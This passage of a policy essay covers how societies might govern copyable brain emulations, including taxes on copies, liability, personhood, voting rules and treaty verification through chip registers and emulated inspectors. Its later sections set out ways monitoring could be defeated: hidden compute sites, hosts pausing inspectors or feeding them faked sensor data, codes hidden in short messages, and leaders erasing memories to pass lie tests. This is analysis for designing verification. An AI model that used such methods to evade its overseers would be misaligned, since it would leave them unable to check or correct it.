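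This would not help those who joined the losing side, and it assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. Bostrom adds that the winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, so he thinks people would do better to create one without the war. But he does not extend his concession to the case where two or three alliances hold one another in check and none wins. Their weaker members might then be protected indefinitely without a singleton. Iceland, for example, has no army and relies on its NATO allies. An emulated society with strict limits on copying might find similar protectors if it had something to offer them, such as a good location, rare skills or a trusted court.

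### What limits would need in order to survive

What a country needs depends on what it wants its limits to achieve. To preserve its own citizens' way of life, it doesn't need to grow as fast as its neighbours. But it must be able to deter attack or have allies who will, its rivals must respect its property, and its voters must tolerate a decline in its relative power. These conditions could hold for generations if growth stays near today's rates, but if economies double every few weeks, they could hold only if the country's defence works against far larger opponents or growth soon runs into physical limits.

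To keep its influence in the world, a country would also need limits that hardly slow its growth. When two economies start out equal, the time until the rival is twice as large is

rival's doubling time ÷ fraction of growth lost

Suppose a country starts level with a rival that doubles in size every four weeks. If a limit reduces the country's growth rate by a fifth, the rival will be twice its size after 20 weeks. If the limit reduces the growth rate by only 1 per cent, that will take nearly eight years, and the fastest growth may have ended by then. Governments could therefore keep a few protections that barely slow growth, such as a ban on torture, even under strong competition, but they might have to give up a tight cap on the number of copies.

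No country could decide on its own what most of the world's emulations would be like. Every power able to grow quickly would need similar limits, whether a singleton imposed them or the powers agreed on them. Carlsmith's distinction between two kinds of competition shows when agreement is possible. Governments that abandon their limits only because they fear one another would all gain if they all kept them. A government that wants growth for its own sake would gain nothing from such an agreement, and the others would have to contain it or accept a shrinking share.

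## Taxes, liability, ownership and votes within one country

A country that can deter its rivals, or persuade them to adopt similar limits, still has to choose its own rules. It might tax copies, license them, make them insure one another or give each less than a full vote. Two early writers on the subject disagreed about how well such rules would work and whom they should protect.

### Hanson against Hughes

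The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's 1994 article in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) and called the future it describes a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied on a mailing list in 2006, and Hanson and Hughes (2007) published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

Hughes feared that a few owners would grow rich while most people lost their jobs, and that frightened voters would then ban emulation. He wanted elected governments to slow the change, guarantee a basic income and limit copying. He also proposed a 50-hour limit on the working week, a ban on drugs or implants that make workers loyal, and a rule that emulations spend at least 30 per cent of their processing time on their own unpaid interests. Under the last rule, an employer would need about 43 per cent more computing (1 ÷ 0.7) for the same work, unless the time off made emulations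 work better.

Hanson denied that he opposed regulation. He said economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is simplest, and add rules afterwards. He asked Hughes who should pay and who should receive. Hughes answered that the rich should pay the poor, but Hanson saw several ways to decide who was poor. If a million copies of one lawyer each earn $1,000 a year, each copy is poor, but together they earn $1 billion. A retired human with $10,000 a year has ten times a copy's income, yet may be unable to afford food and rent. The poor might also include copies that were never made because the law forbade it, since they have nothing at all.

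Hanson leaned towards treating each copy as a separate person, since copies soon diverge, and towards counting people who might exist. On that view, a limit on copying that prevents ten million worthwhile lives does great harm, though he didn't think this settled the matter. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights. Such a limit would reduce the country's output somewhat on either view, but the lives it prevents count as a loss only on Hanson's.

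The same question arises over who should receive a basic income, which would soon run out of money if digital minds could be copied freely. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that giving money where it does the most good wouldn't help humans, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

### Taxing copies

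Hanson advised that politicians who felt forced to act should tax copies instead of forbidding them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose. The earlier example shows how little this might cost. In it, a trade has 1,000 workers, hardware costs $1,000 a year, and the wage falls with the square root of the number of workers. If the government taxes each copy, copying stops when the wage equals the cost of hardware plus the tax.

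| Yearly tax on each copy | Copies | Wage before tax | Tax raised | Income of the trade's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | $1,000 | none | $10 billion |
| $100 | 8.3 million | $1,100 | $0.8 billion | $9.1 billion |
| $1,000 | 2.5 million | $2,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| $9,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $0.9 billion | $1 billion |

The 1,000 original workers lose $99,000 a year each, or $99 million in total. A tax of about $10 a copy would raise that much and reduce the number of copies by only 2 per cent. Raising the tax above $1,000 would bring in less money, because it would prevent too many copies.

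Hanson conceded that if each copy counts as a person, this is a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. In the example, however, the copies' wage rises by enough to cover the tax, so they don't become poorer. Their employers bear the cost, and the only emulations who lose are those that are never made.

Compensating the original workers is cheap here because output grows so much. If the wage were inversely proportional to the number of workers, total wages would stay at $100 million however many copies there were. A tax on copies that fully compensated the original workers would take 99 per cent of those wages, and copying would stop at 1,000 workers, no more than before. But without the tax, the owners' income would rise by about $460 million, so the government could tax the owners instead. In the table's first row, taxing away a quarter of the owners' $10 billion would also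 raise as much as the best tax on copies. A tax on owners wouldn't discourage copying directly, though growth would slow if they reinvested less or moved their capital abroad.

Owners could avoid a tax on each copy by running fewer, faster emulations. An owner who replaced ten copies with one running ten times as fast would use about as much hardware but pay a tenth of the tax. Taxing the computing that emulations use would prevent this. It would still be hard to decide who counts as an emulation if people come to move between bodies, merge with one another and add software to their minds, as Giulio Prisco suggested in a comment on the debate.

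Bostrom would use taxes to influence which minds multiply. A government could stop his "mindless outsourcers" by banning the outsourcing of thought to separate modules, but he expects a ban to be expensive because such outsourcing may be the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax it and to subsidise minds that still enjoy life for its own sake. With a 20 per cent tax on modules, firms would use them only where they cost at least a sixth less, before tax, than a whole mind.

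Bostrom argues that without a subsidy, even people who value such minds would leave the cost of supporting them to others, because each person's contribution would make almost no difference to the distant future. Minds that enjoy life today may also lose that enjoyment or make copies that never had it.

The tax office would have to decide which minds qualify. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and a firm could train its workers to laugh and play music whenever an inspector was watching. The office could more easily check whether a mind is a complete emulation of a human brain or an assembly of parts. But a tax based on design would penalise any new kind of mind that was just as happy as an emulation.

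### Giving people shares early

If owners gain most from emulation, a government could make everyone an owner. In the example, the owners' income rises a hundredfold, so the annual income of a fund with 1 per cent of the trade's capital would rise from $1 million to $100 million, enough to replace the wages of all 1,000 workers.

If shares yield 5 per cent a year, this stake would cost $20 million before the change, or $20,000 for each worker. Once investors expect emulation, they will bid up the price, perhaps a hundredfold, to $2 million for each worker. So a government has to buy the stake before then, when voters have the least reason to pay for it. The fund would hardly slow growth, because it would add nothing to the cost of a copy.

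Hughes asked whether Hanson meant to give shares to everyone in rich and poor countries alike, and said he would welcome that. People would also have to keep their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state firms in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small group of buyers gained control of valuable companies. Alaska has avoided this problem by keeping its oil fund publicly owned and paying residents a yearly dividend. Owners could still bypass such a fund by running their emulations in new companies, so the fund would need a stake in those companies too.

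Humans might do well with a tiny share of a much larger economy. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. They think this might be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. But humans would find it hard to keep their 0.01 per cent once digital minds vastly outnumbered them.

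### Licences, endowments and minimum wages

A government that wants fewer copies can limit their number with licences. If it auctioned 100,000 licences in the example, each would sell for about $9,000 a year, so it would collect as much as from a $9,000 tax. The two policies differ when hardware gets cheaper. If the cost of running a copy fell from $1,000 to $100 a year, the number of copies under a $1,000 tax would rise from 2.5 million to 8.3 million. A cap would keep the number at 2.5 million, but each licence and each illegal copy would become more valuable.

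To defend limits on copying, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably restrict this, because a few people would otherwise have enormous numbers of children and bankrupt the welfare system. The law might set quotas, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for these humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

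To pay for $1,000 of hardware a year indefinitely, a copy would need an endowment of $20,000 at 5 per cent interest. The effect of requiring makers to provide this endowment depends on whether they may claim the copy's wages in return. If they may, they are only paying the hardware bill in advance, and copying continues until wages fall to not much above $1,000 a year. A copy that couldn't find work would keep running at its maker's expense, so makers would avoid creating copies that might not find work. If makers may claim nothing, they can't profit from copying and will make copies only because they want them to exist.

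Fast growth might make endowments cheaper. At an interest rate of 100 per cent a year, $1,000 would be enough. But when growth slowed and interest rates fell, copies with small endowments would run out of money unless they had saved or found work.

In his debate with Hughes, Hanson doubted that any law could keep wages far above the free-market level. He imagined that the hardware to run one emulation costs $1 a year, the law has raised the yearly wage to $100, and an emulation called John Smith needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. Running 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't complain. To stop him, the government might have to inspect every computer able to run an emulation, or know how many workers each product requires. It would also have to prevent "free wage zones" elsewhere,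 which Hughes agreed would take global governance.

A large enough fine could deter Smith, who saves $990,000 a year by cheating. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of catching him each year, the yearly fine must exceed $9.9 million. If the chance is 1 per cent, it must exceed $99 million, which he probably couldn't pay. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise wages at most about tenfold. At a legal wage of $10, Smith would save only $90,000 a year, and a fine of just over $900,000 would deter him if the chance of being caught were 10 per cent.

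Hughes compared the problem to speeding. He broke the limit every day on his way to work but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take too many police. Electronic monitoring could make enforcement cheap, and voters could then decide whether they wanted the limit. He is right that cheaper inspection makes stricter laws practical, but looking for hidden copies is more intrusive than filming a public road, because inspectors must search private computers, including those in which law-abiding emulations live.

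### Who pays for a copy's crime

A fine is useless if the offender can't pay it. A copy that spends its whole income on hardware has nothing to lose except its life, and some copies won't mind dying. Smith could have a copy commit a fraud and then delete itself.

In 1994 Hanson suggested holding all copies of a person responsible for what any one of them does. Courts would impose fines where possible, and families of copies could buy insurance so that one member's crime wouldn't ruin the others. He called this a workable rule, though perhaps not the best one. A family of a million members, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing a crime in a given year, should expect ten crimes a year. If the fine is $1 million for each crime, the family should expect to pay $10 million a year, or $10 per member.

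A premium of $10 would hardly slow growth, and it would give the family a reason to watch its members and to stop copying a saved state whose copies often went wrong. Insurers would probably offer discounts to families that let them inspect members' minds, which might leave members with little privacy. Insurers would also charge more to new families without a record, which would give established families an advantage.

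Medieval England had a similar system, called frankpledge, in which groups of about ten men had to produce any member accused of a crime or pay a fine. These men lived near one another, but a copy that branched off ten years ago and works on another continent can't restrain its relative. Making it pay punishes it for an origin it didn't choose.

A copy's guilt depends partly on when it branched off. Suppose a woman decides to commit a robbery and then makes ten copies, one of which carries it out. All eleven remember the decision, but only one acted on it. A copy made from the robber afterwards would remember committing the crime, while one restored from a state saved a year earlier would have had no part in it. Since criminal law seldom punishes a private intention, a court might imprison the robber and any copies made from it after the crime, and ask the others only to help compensate the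 victim.

Criminals could escape family liability by disguising a copy's origin. If every running emulation had to be insured and registered under its original scan, honest landlords and data centres could turn away any without proof of both. The law would also need an exception for stolen copies. Otherwise, if pirates stole a lawyer's scan, she might have to pay for crimes they forced her copies to commit.

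### Who owns a scan

Family liability and Hanson's loans both assume that emulations can own money. Under existing law, it isn't clear that they would own even themselves.

The first scans would destroy the brain, so a court would probably treat the person as dead and pass any property to the heirs. The emulation might remember owning a house that now belonged to the person's children. The closest American precedent for ownership of the scan may be the case of John Moore, whose doctor used cells from his spleen to develop a patented cell line. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California rejected Moore's claim to own the cells after their removal, but ruled that the doctor should have told him about his financial interest. A laboratory that explained its plans might therefore own the scan. The European Union's main data protection law would give little help, because it covers only living people.

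If the laboratory owned the scan, it could make copies without asking anyone. If every copy owned it, whichever copy would accept the worst terms could authorise more copies on behalf of all of them. A safer law would allow each emulation to copy only its own current state, and give the original scan to independent trustees who had to follow the scanned person's written instructions. Investors would then pay for fewer scans, since they couldn't count on unlimited copies, but each copy would at least remember agreeing to the terms.

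That kind of consent may not exist. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company spends millions of subjective years making her safe and useful, deletes many versions of her along the way, and then sells her services without paying her. Emma can't vote, own property or make contracts. The volunteers agreed to have their brains scanned, but none of them could consent on her behalf.

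Bradley and Saad argue that even if Emma says she enjoys preparing tax returns, she hasn't freely consented, because the company shaped her attitudes and controls her completely. They also reject self-defence as an excuse for deleting her. Many of the deleted versions were too confused to threaten anybody, and the company created any danger from the later ones. Giving later copies pleasant lives wouldn't make up for harming earlier ones, because the copies are different people.

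This argument relies on ordinary judgments about how to treat people and assumes that Emma is very probably conscious. It is convincing against an owner who deletes emulations as he pleases, but less decisive when an emulation agrees that her copy will run for one day, knowing that the copy will remember having agreed. The law could permit such contracts but let the copy change its mind, and the employer would then have to store it instead of deleting it. If a year's experience changed ten terabytes of the file, as in the earlier example, and storage cost $20 a terabyte, keeping the changes would cost $200, and keeping one day's changes should cost much less.

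An employer could get round a ban on owning emulations by renting them their computers, lending them the money for their creation, and charging so much for both that they could never leave. Hughes mentioned that governments had once outlawed company towns, where the employer owned the workers' houses and shops. The equivalent protection for emulations would be a right to move to another computer and a limit on the debt a copy can owe when it is created. Lenders would then finance fewer copies, which would slow growth somewhat.

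### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Several American states have passed laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The laws also deny personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment, and their supporters were partly reacting to campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes.

It is debatable whether "artificial intelligence" includes emulations. A court might reason that it does, because an emulation is a computer program that does intellectual work. The emulation's lawyer could answer that its intelligence isn't artificial, because it came from a human brain. That argument would be harder to make under a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, which defines AI as software or a machine capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, a definition that fits an emulation almost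 exactly.

Even if the lawyer won, the emulation wouldn't automatically become a person. In federal statutes, the words "person" and "human being" include every member of Homo sapiens who is born alive. The emulation wasn't born and may have no body. But the definition doesn't explicitly exclude anyone else, so a court could still extend the words to others.

Denying emulations personhood would defeat both Hanson's and Hughes's proposals. An emulation that isn't a person can't borrow money, buy insurance, keep its wages or pay a fine. A human or a company would have to do all this for it and would in practice own it.

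### A million votes

If every copy were a person with a full vote, a rich candidate could buy an election by copying a supporter. At $1,000 a year for each computer, running a million copies at once for one day would cost about $2.7 million. If voting lasted 30 days, a thousand computers could each run a thousand copies one after another, for 43 minutes each, at a total cost of about $82,000.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop people from gaining votes that way. They suggest, among other things, that people who make copies share their voting power with the copies. Hughes tentatively proposed a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. A compromise would be to let the votes of a family of copies rise with the square root of its size, as some reformers have proposed for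 countries in international bodies. The law could also make new copies wait before voting.

The table applies these rules to a country with 50 million human voters and 100 million emulations, who are all copies of 1,000 people.

| Rule | Emulations' share of the vote | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each copy | 67% | Make more copies before an election |
| One vote shared by all copies of a person | 0.002% | Disguise a copy's origin |
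| Family votes rise with the square root of its size | 0.6% | Split one family into several |
| Full vote after 18 years | None at first, 67% after 18 years | Make copies early |
| Two chambers | 67% in one, 0.002% in the other | Block the other side's laws |

Making copies share one vote removes any electoral reason to create them, but it leaves two-thirds of the population with almost no say. Human siblings each get a full vote, and copies who had lived separate lives for decades would ask why they didn't. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to Emma, who came from thousands of people.

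A delay before new copies can vote is fairer, but it would have to run in calendar years, because an emulation at a hundred times human speed would experience 18 years in 66 days. The delay would stop a candidate from buying next month's election, but a patient family could still take power eventually, since copies who earn their own living cost nothing to keep until they can vote. A delay would work best with a limit on copying, so that the country could decide how many new voters it would have in 18 years.

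If humans and emulations each had a legislative chamber, each could block laws that favoured the other. The tax and property rules in force when the deadlock began would probably last. Both sides would therefore gain most by settling those rules before the chambers first met, when emulations would have few or no votes.

### Integration and revolt

An emulated majority with few votes and heavy taxes might stop obeying the law. Hanson argued in 1994 that the best way to keep the peace was to let emulations live among humans and use the same institutions to trade and borrow. He thought it would be unwise to banish them to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property.

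Hanson asked why short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people. One reason is that blond people might be next, and nobody knows where the killing would end. Another is that short people have tall friends and colleagues. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or slaves and their masters.

The comparison with short and tall people is only partly reassuring. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda lived as neighbours and often married one another, but this didn't prevent the genocide of 1994. Emulations, unlike short people, could also double in number every few weeks and think a hundred times faster than everyone else. Integration gives both sides something to lose from conflict, but emulations would have less to lose as the human share of the economy shrinks.

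Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to protect humans and will design later minds to do the same. They think it is morally problematic to engineer someone's preferences to secure consent, and note that people would probably object to genetically engineering children for this purpose. With emulations, a government could instead scan people who already held such views, though it would still be choosing its future voters.

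Hughes was more afraid of a revolt by humans, who might ban emulation if they expected it to bring them only unemployment. In the worked example, a tax of $10 a copy would be low enough for Hanson and would raise enough to pay the displaced workers their full former wages. Human voters could pass such a tax before the first copies existed, but the copies could repeal it if each later received a full vote.

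## What rival states could agree and how they could check it

A tax on copies works only while employers can't move their emulations to a country without one. Rival states could prevent such moves by agreeing on common limits. But if unrestricted copying makes an economy grow faster, each state would gain by signing the agreement and then cheating. So no state is likely to keep its promise for long unless it can check on the others.

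### What a treaty could limit

States could limit how many people anyone may scan, how many copies may run, how far operators may alter a mind, or what armies may do with emulations.

| The treaty limits | Inspectors would have to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human scanning | Scanning factories, sales of microscopes, and the tissue going in | Laboratories use the same machines on animals |
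| Number of copies | Every computer able to run an emulation, and what it is running | Ever smaller computers become powerful enough |
| Risky alterations of minds | The emulation's file, its earlier saved states and a record of changes | Ordinary learning changes the file too |
| Military use | Orders, weapons and military computers | A civilian emulation can become a soldier within hours |

A limit on human scanning would be the easiest to check as long as each scan takes thousands of microscopes. Inspectors could distinguish human from animal scanning partly by its scale. A human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so a factory able to scan one human brain a year could scan five or more mouse brains a day, and few laboratories would have a use for that many. But the limit would not restrict copying people who have already been scanned.

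To enforce a limit on copies, inspectors have to check the computers that states declare and find the ones they don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem the same way for AI. At a declared data centre, inspectors could compare the owner's account with the machine's capacity. If the centre can perform 10²² operations a second and an emulation needs 10¹⁹, it can run at most 1,000 emulations at human speed. An owner who reports 600 must explain how the other 40 per cent of the capacity is used. Better software might later allow the same machine to run more copies, so it would be easier for states to limit the computing power that emulations use than to count copies.

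States might want to limit alterations to emulations because competition would reward dangerous ones. Shulman expects that when any gain in productivity lets a group expand enormously, operators will feel pressure to make changes that improve an emulation's work but raise the risk of insanity or a change of values. A year of work would also change an emulation's file, so inspectors could not detect tampering just by comparing the file with the original scan. They could instead take a saved state from the start of a day, feed it everything the emulation saw and heard that day, and run the day again. If the operator had also recorded the model's random noise, the rerun would end in exactly the same state unless someone had secretly altered the emulation. Baker and colleagues discuss rerunning parts of AI programs for the same purpose. With emulations, the check would expose a person's private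 thoughts and create another copy who has to live through the day.

A general ban on military use would be the hardest to check, because an operator could load an emulated civilian pilot onto an army computer in an afternoon, whereas a tractor factory needs months to switch to making tanks. Inspectors could more easily check a narrow rule, such as a ban on emulations controlling nuclear weapons, by examining the weapons' control systems. Governments guard these systems closely, though American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles until 2020.

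### Why early emulations would be easier to find

The 2026 memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 such chips at about 130 megawatts, so one emulation would draw about 26 megawatts. The paper also cites an estimate that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. The table shows what would happen if that rate continued and nothing else changed.

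| Years of progress | Power for one emulation | What its computer would look like from outside | Emulations that 10 megawatts could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 megawatts | A data centre with cooling towers | None at full speed |
| 2 | 10 megawatts | About the smallest site that satellites reliably find | 1 |
| 7 | 1 megawatt | A building with a hospital's air conditioning | 10 |
| 12 | 92 kilowatts | A shipping container | 108 |
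| 20 | 2 kilowatts | An ordinary room | 4,650 |

The descriptions of the larger sites are based on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines the size at which each method of finding hidden computers stops working. Cooling towers can reveal a site with 10,000 H100 chips, because it needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor and buildings that small very rarely have them. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a supermarket. Electricity records also become less useful for smaller sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips.

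Their figure of 10 megawatts for satellites comes from a single test, in which a program found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the test didn't include anyone trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A state could also avoid the public electricity grid by using a reactor like those on aircraft carriers, some of which produce more than 100 megawatts.

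The number of chips in the world limits how much a state could hide now. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced nearly 16 million to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips would run about 50 emulations, which could give a state a secret lead in designing weapons but wouldn't transform its economy.

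Early research on emulated minds would also be easier to police than AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods in two well-known AI models, and that no known technique would reliably detect so few chips. An experiment on a whole emulated mind would at first need 2,500 times as many.

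As sites shrink, inspectors would do better to track chips than to search for buildings. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three make the fast memory those chips use, so states could register each new chip at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect registration to keep working long after searches fail, although they consider only specialised AI chips, not home computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that relies on such tracking. The treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips, whereas a satellite could reliably find only groups at least 600 times larger, roughly.

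States would have to start a register of chips years before emulations became cheap, because chips that owners had already hidden would never appear in it. States also can't count on an early period when every emulation needs a power station. If neuroscience came late, even the first emulations could be efficient, as in some runs of the *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*.

### When a state would keep its promise

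A government that considers only its own advantage will comply if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that inspectors detect cheating, L is the loss it would then suffer, and G is what it would gain by cheating. As with fines for employers who run secret copies, the penalty must be larger if the chance of detection is smaller. Governments also obey treaties out of habit or concern for their reputation. But a government that expects its rivals to cheat and then conquer it may value its own cheating above any possible fine.

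Delay makes this condition much harder to meet. If a cheater's output doubles every T weeks and inspectors take D weeks to catch it, its output will have grown by a factor of

2^(D/T)

If a cheater doubles in size every four weeks and is caught after twelve, it will be eight times larger by then. Whether anyone can still punish it depends on how much the honest states have grown in the meantime.

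| Weeks until detection | Cheater doubles every 4 weeks, others don't grow | Every 4 weeks, others every 5 | Every year, others every 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times larger | 1.15 times | 1.01 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 1.5 times | 1.03 times |
| 26 | 90 times | 2.5 times | 1.07 times |
| 52 | 8,200 times | 6 times | 1.15 times |

A complete ban on emulation would be close to the first column of results, and a modest limit would be close to one of the others. The stricter the treaty, the faster inspectors must work. Inspectors who took twelve weeks would be far too slow to save a ban, but they might be quick enough for a treaty that allowed much copying and forbade only the worst abuses.

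Inspectors can also lose ground even if they are certain to succeed in the end. Suppose they search every four weeks and have a chance q of finding the cheater each time, while the cheater doubles between searches. After n searches it is still hidden with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and if so it is 2ⁿ times as large. Multiplying these gives the average amount of hidden cheating:

(2 × (1 − q))ⁿ

This amount grows by a fifth with each search if the search has a 40 per cent chance of finding a cheater, and shrinks by a fifth if the chance is 60 per cent. To make it shrink, inspectors therefore need a better than even chance of finding a cheater in each doubling time.

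A secret project would at least have to start small. If it began with a thousandth of a country's output and doubled every four weeks, it would need about 40 weeks to match the country's original output. A site that started at one megawatt would pass ten megawatts after 13 weeks. Its owner could spread the work over many small sites, but would still have to obtain twice as many chips every four weeks, which a register should reveal.

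### Inspectors copied from both sides

Human inspectors would be too slow to watch fast emulations, which could experience years between monthly visits. Shulman suggests that states could use emulations as inspectors, which could run as fast as the minds they watched. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of people it trusts. Their joint teams would work like this:

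1. Each state contributes its own copies to every team, so neither has to take the other's word.
2. The team runs inside a program whose code everyone can read, and which protects the inspectors from tampering.
3. All the inspectors see the same readings from cameras and other sensors.
4. Each inspector has a separate way to alert the world, so the other side's copies can't silence it.
5. Every message is short and public, which leaves little room for secret codes.
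6. Operators regularly return the team to a saved state, so that it forgets whatever it has learned about the host.

States often refuse inspections because the inspectors might be spies. A team that can report only violations, and then forgets everything else, could in principle inspect a weapons laboratory without giving away the laboratory's secrets.

The inspectors' messages would have to be very short. Ten letters have 26¹⁰ possible combinations, or about 141 trillion, which is enough to give each patch of four square metres on the Earth's surface its own code. A ten-letter message could therefore reveal the position of a missile. A safer system would let inspectors choose only between "no violation", "violation" and "further inspection needed".

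Forgetting also has drawbacks. A team that starts afresh every week can't notice that a building's electricity use has risen a little each month. To catch such trends, it would need notes that only later teams could read, and the program would have to protect those notes as carefully as the inspectors themselves. A host that found a lie the team believed could also repeat it after every reset.

Shulman's plan requires both sides to already have accurate emulations whose loyalty they have tested, and hardware cheap enough to run them in large numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Two inspectors at each would mean 20,000 to 60,000 emulations. The hardware would cost $20 billion to $60 billion at $1 million per emulation, or $20 million to $60 million at $1,000 per emulation. Joint teams could therefore become affordable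 only at about the time copying became hard to control. Human inspectors would have to do the work until then.

Above all, the inspectors need a computer that the host can't interfere with. If the host controls the power switch, it can pause the team, move the evidence and restart the team. The team wouldn't notice the gap without an independent clock. The host could also show them recorded pictures of an empty room. Open code doesn't solve this, because the chip that runs it may contain a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues propose attaching monitoring devices to AI chips and want all sides to vet each device. They say engineers still have to work out how to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

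### Forgetful leaders and unfair bargains

In the "Unification by treaty" section of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether advanced digital minds would find it easier to agree than people do. A treaty could prevent wars, slow the development of dangerous machines, protect emulations from abuse and, if it also controlled population, guarantee everyone a decent living. But he notes that states already fail to make many agreements that would benefit them all, and he isn't sure that new technology will make compliance easier to check, since it will also provide new ways to hide violations.

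Reliable lie detection would help, because inspectors could regularly ask officials whether they knew of any violation. Bostrom points out that a leader could beat the test by ordering his subordinates to cheat and conceal it from him, then having his own memory of the order erased. A biological leader would need advanced brain technology for this, but an emulated leader would only have to return to a state saved before he gave the order.

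States could respond by continually testing their leaders for any intention to cheat and keeping a record of every restored mental state. Bostrom warns that this must begin before anyone can arrange a secret programme, because a leader who had already cheated and forgotten it would pass every later test.

Even states that could check each other perfectly might fail to agree on terms. Suppose they want to limit the world to 100 million copies, and one country has 4 per cent of the world's people and 40 per cent of its computers. It will ask for 40 million copies, while more populous countries offer it 4 million. Bostrom adds that digital minds may be able to bind themselves to a demand and prove that they have done so. If a state whose participation is essential commits to accepting no less than 99 per cent of the gains, the others must give in or get nothing. They could protect themselves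 by committing in advance to refuse unfair offers, but two states that had bound themselves to incompatible demands could end up at war.

### Clubs and shared benefits

States that couldn't agree on worldwide inspections could still form a club whose members kept to the limits and refused to trade with anyone who broke them. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted its members' trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Every country eventually joined, and use of the banned chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. Industry helped by soon finding substitutes, so members gave up little by joining.

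A country that broke limits on copying might gain far more. Suppose exclusion from the club costs it a tenth of its output, but its economy now doubles every four weeks while the members' economies double every five. After about three weeks, it will be better off than if it had obeyed. If it instead grew by 4 per cent a year and the members by 3, this would take 11 years. So a general trade embargo would be a serious threat at today's growth rates but hardly any threat at Hanson's.

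An embargo on chips would be stronger, because it would slow the growth itself. A violator that couldn't buy computers would have nothing to run more copies on. The club would need to include the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for printing them, and the embargo would stop working once the violator learned to make its own chips.

A club could also offer rewards. If a violator would lose a share B of the members' future gains as well as suffering the penalty, the condition for compliance becomes

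p × (L + B) > G

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give two reasons for sharing the gains from advanced AI, and both also apply to emulation. First, people who bear part of the risk deserve part of the benefit, even if they have never heard of the project. Second, while nobody knows who will win, anyone averse to risk should want an agreement that works like insurance. They calculate that 5 per cent of world output could pay every human $40,000 a year once the economy was 50 to 75 times larger. That growth would take about 24 weeks if output doubled every four weeks, but roughly a century at 4 per cent a year.

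The insurance argument works only before the winner is known. Afterwards the winner would get nothing in return for its payments and might stop making them. Members could make the promise harder to break by exchanging shares in one another's emulation companies at the start, though a government could still confiscate the shares.

Members would still have to watch one another's large computers. Baker and colleagues describe six fairly independent ways to do this for AI: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They think each could work alone if fully developed, but engineers have yet to build or test much of the equipment. Whistleblower schemes could start soonest. Scher cites an American scheme for financial crime that pays informants 10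 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

He also suggests offering asylum to an informant's family. For an emulation, the equivalent would be a computer abroad where it and its fellow copies could run safely. But an employer that checked every outgoing message could delete the informant before anyone heard from it, so human technicians would probably remain more useful informants.

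### What earlier agreements achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Only nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is part of the reason, along with American and Soviet pressure on their allies. One of the treaty's failures was in Iraq, where the chance of detection was too low because inspectors visited only the sites the government declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found a large secret programme, some of it in buildings next to those they had been visiting.

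The penalty for breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty was too small to stop North Korea from building a bomb. Inspectors found in 1992 that the country's plutonium didn't match its declaration, but nobody was willing to risk a war to act on the warning. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors' finding.

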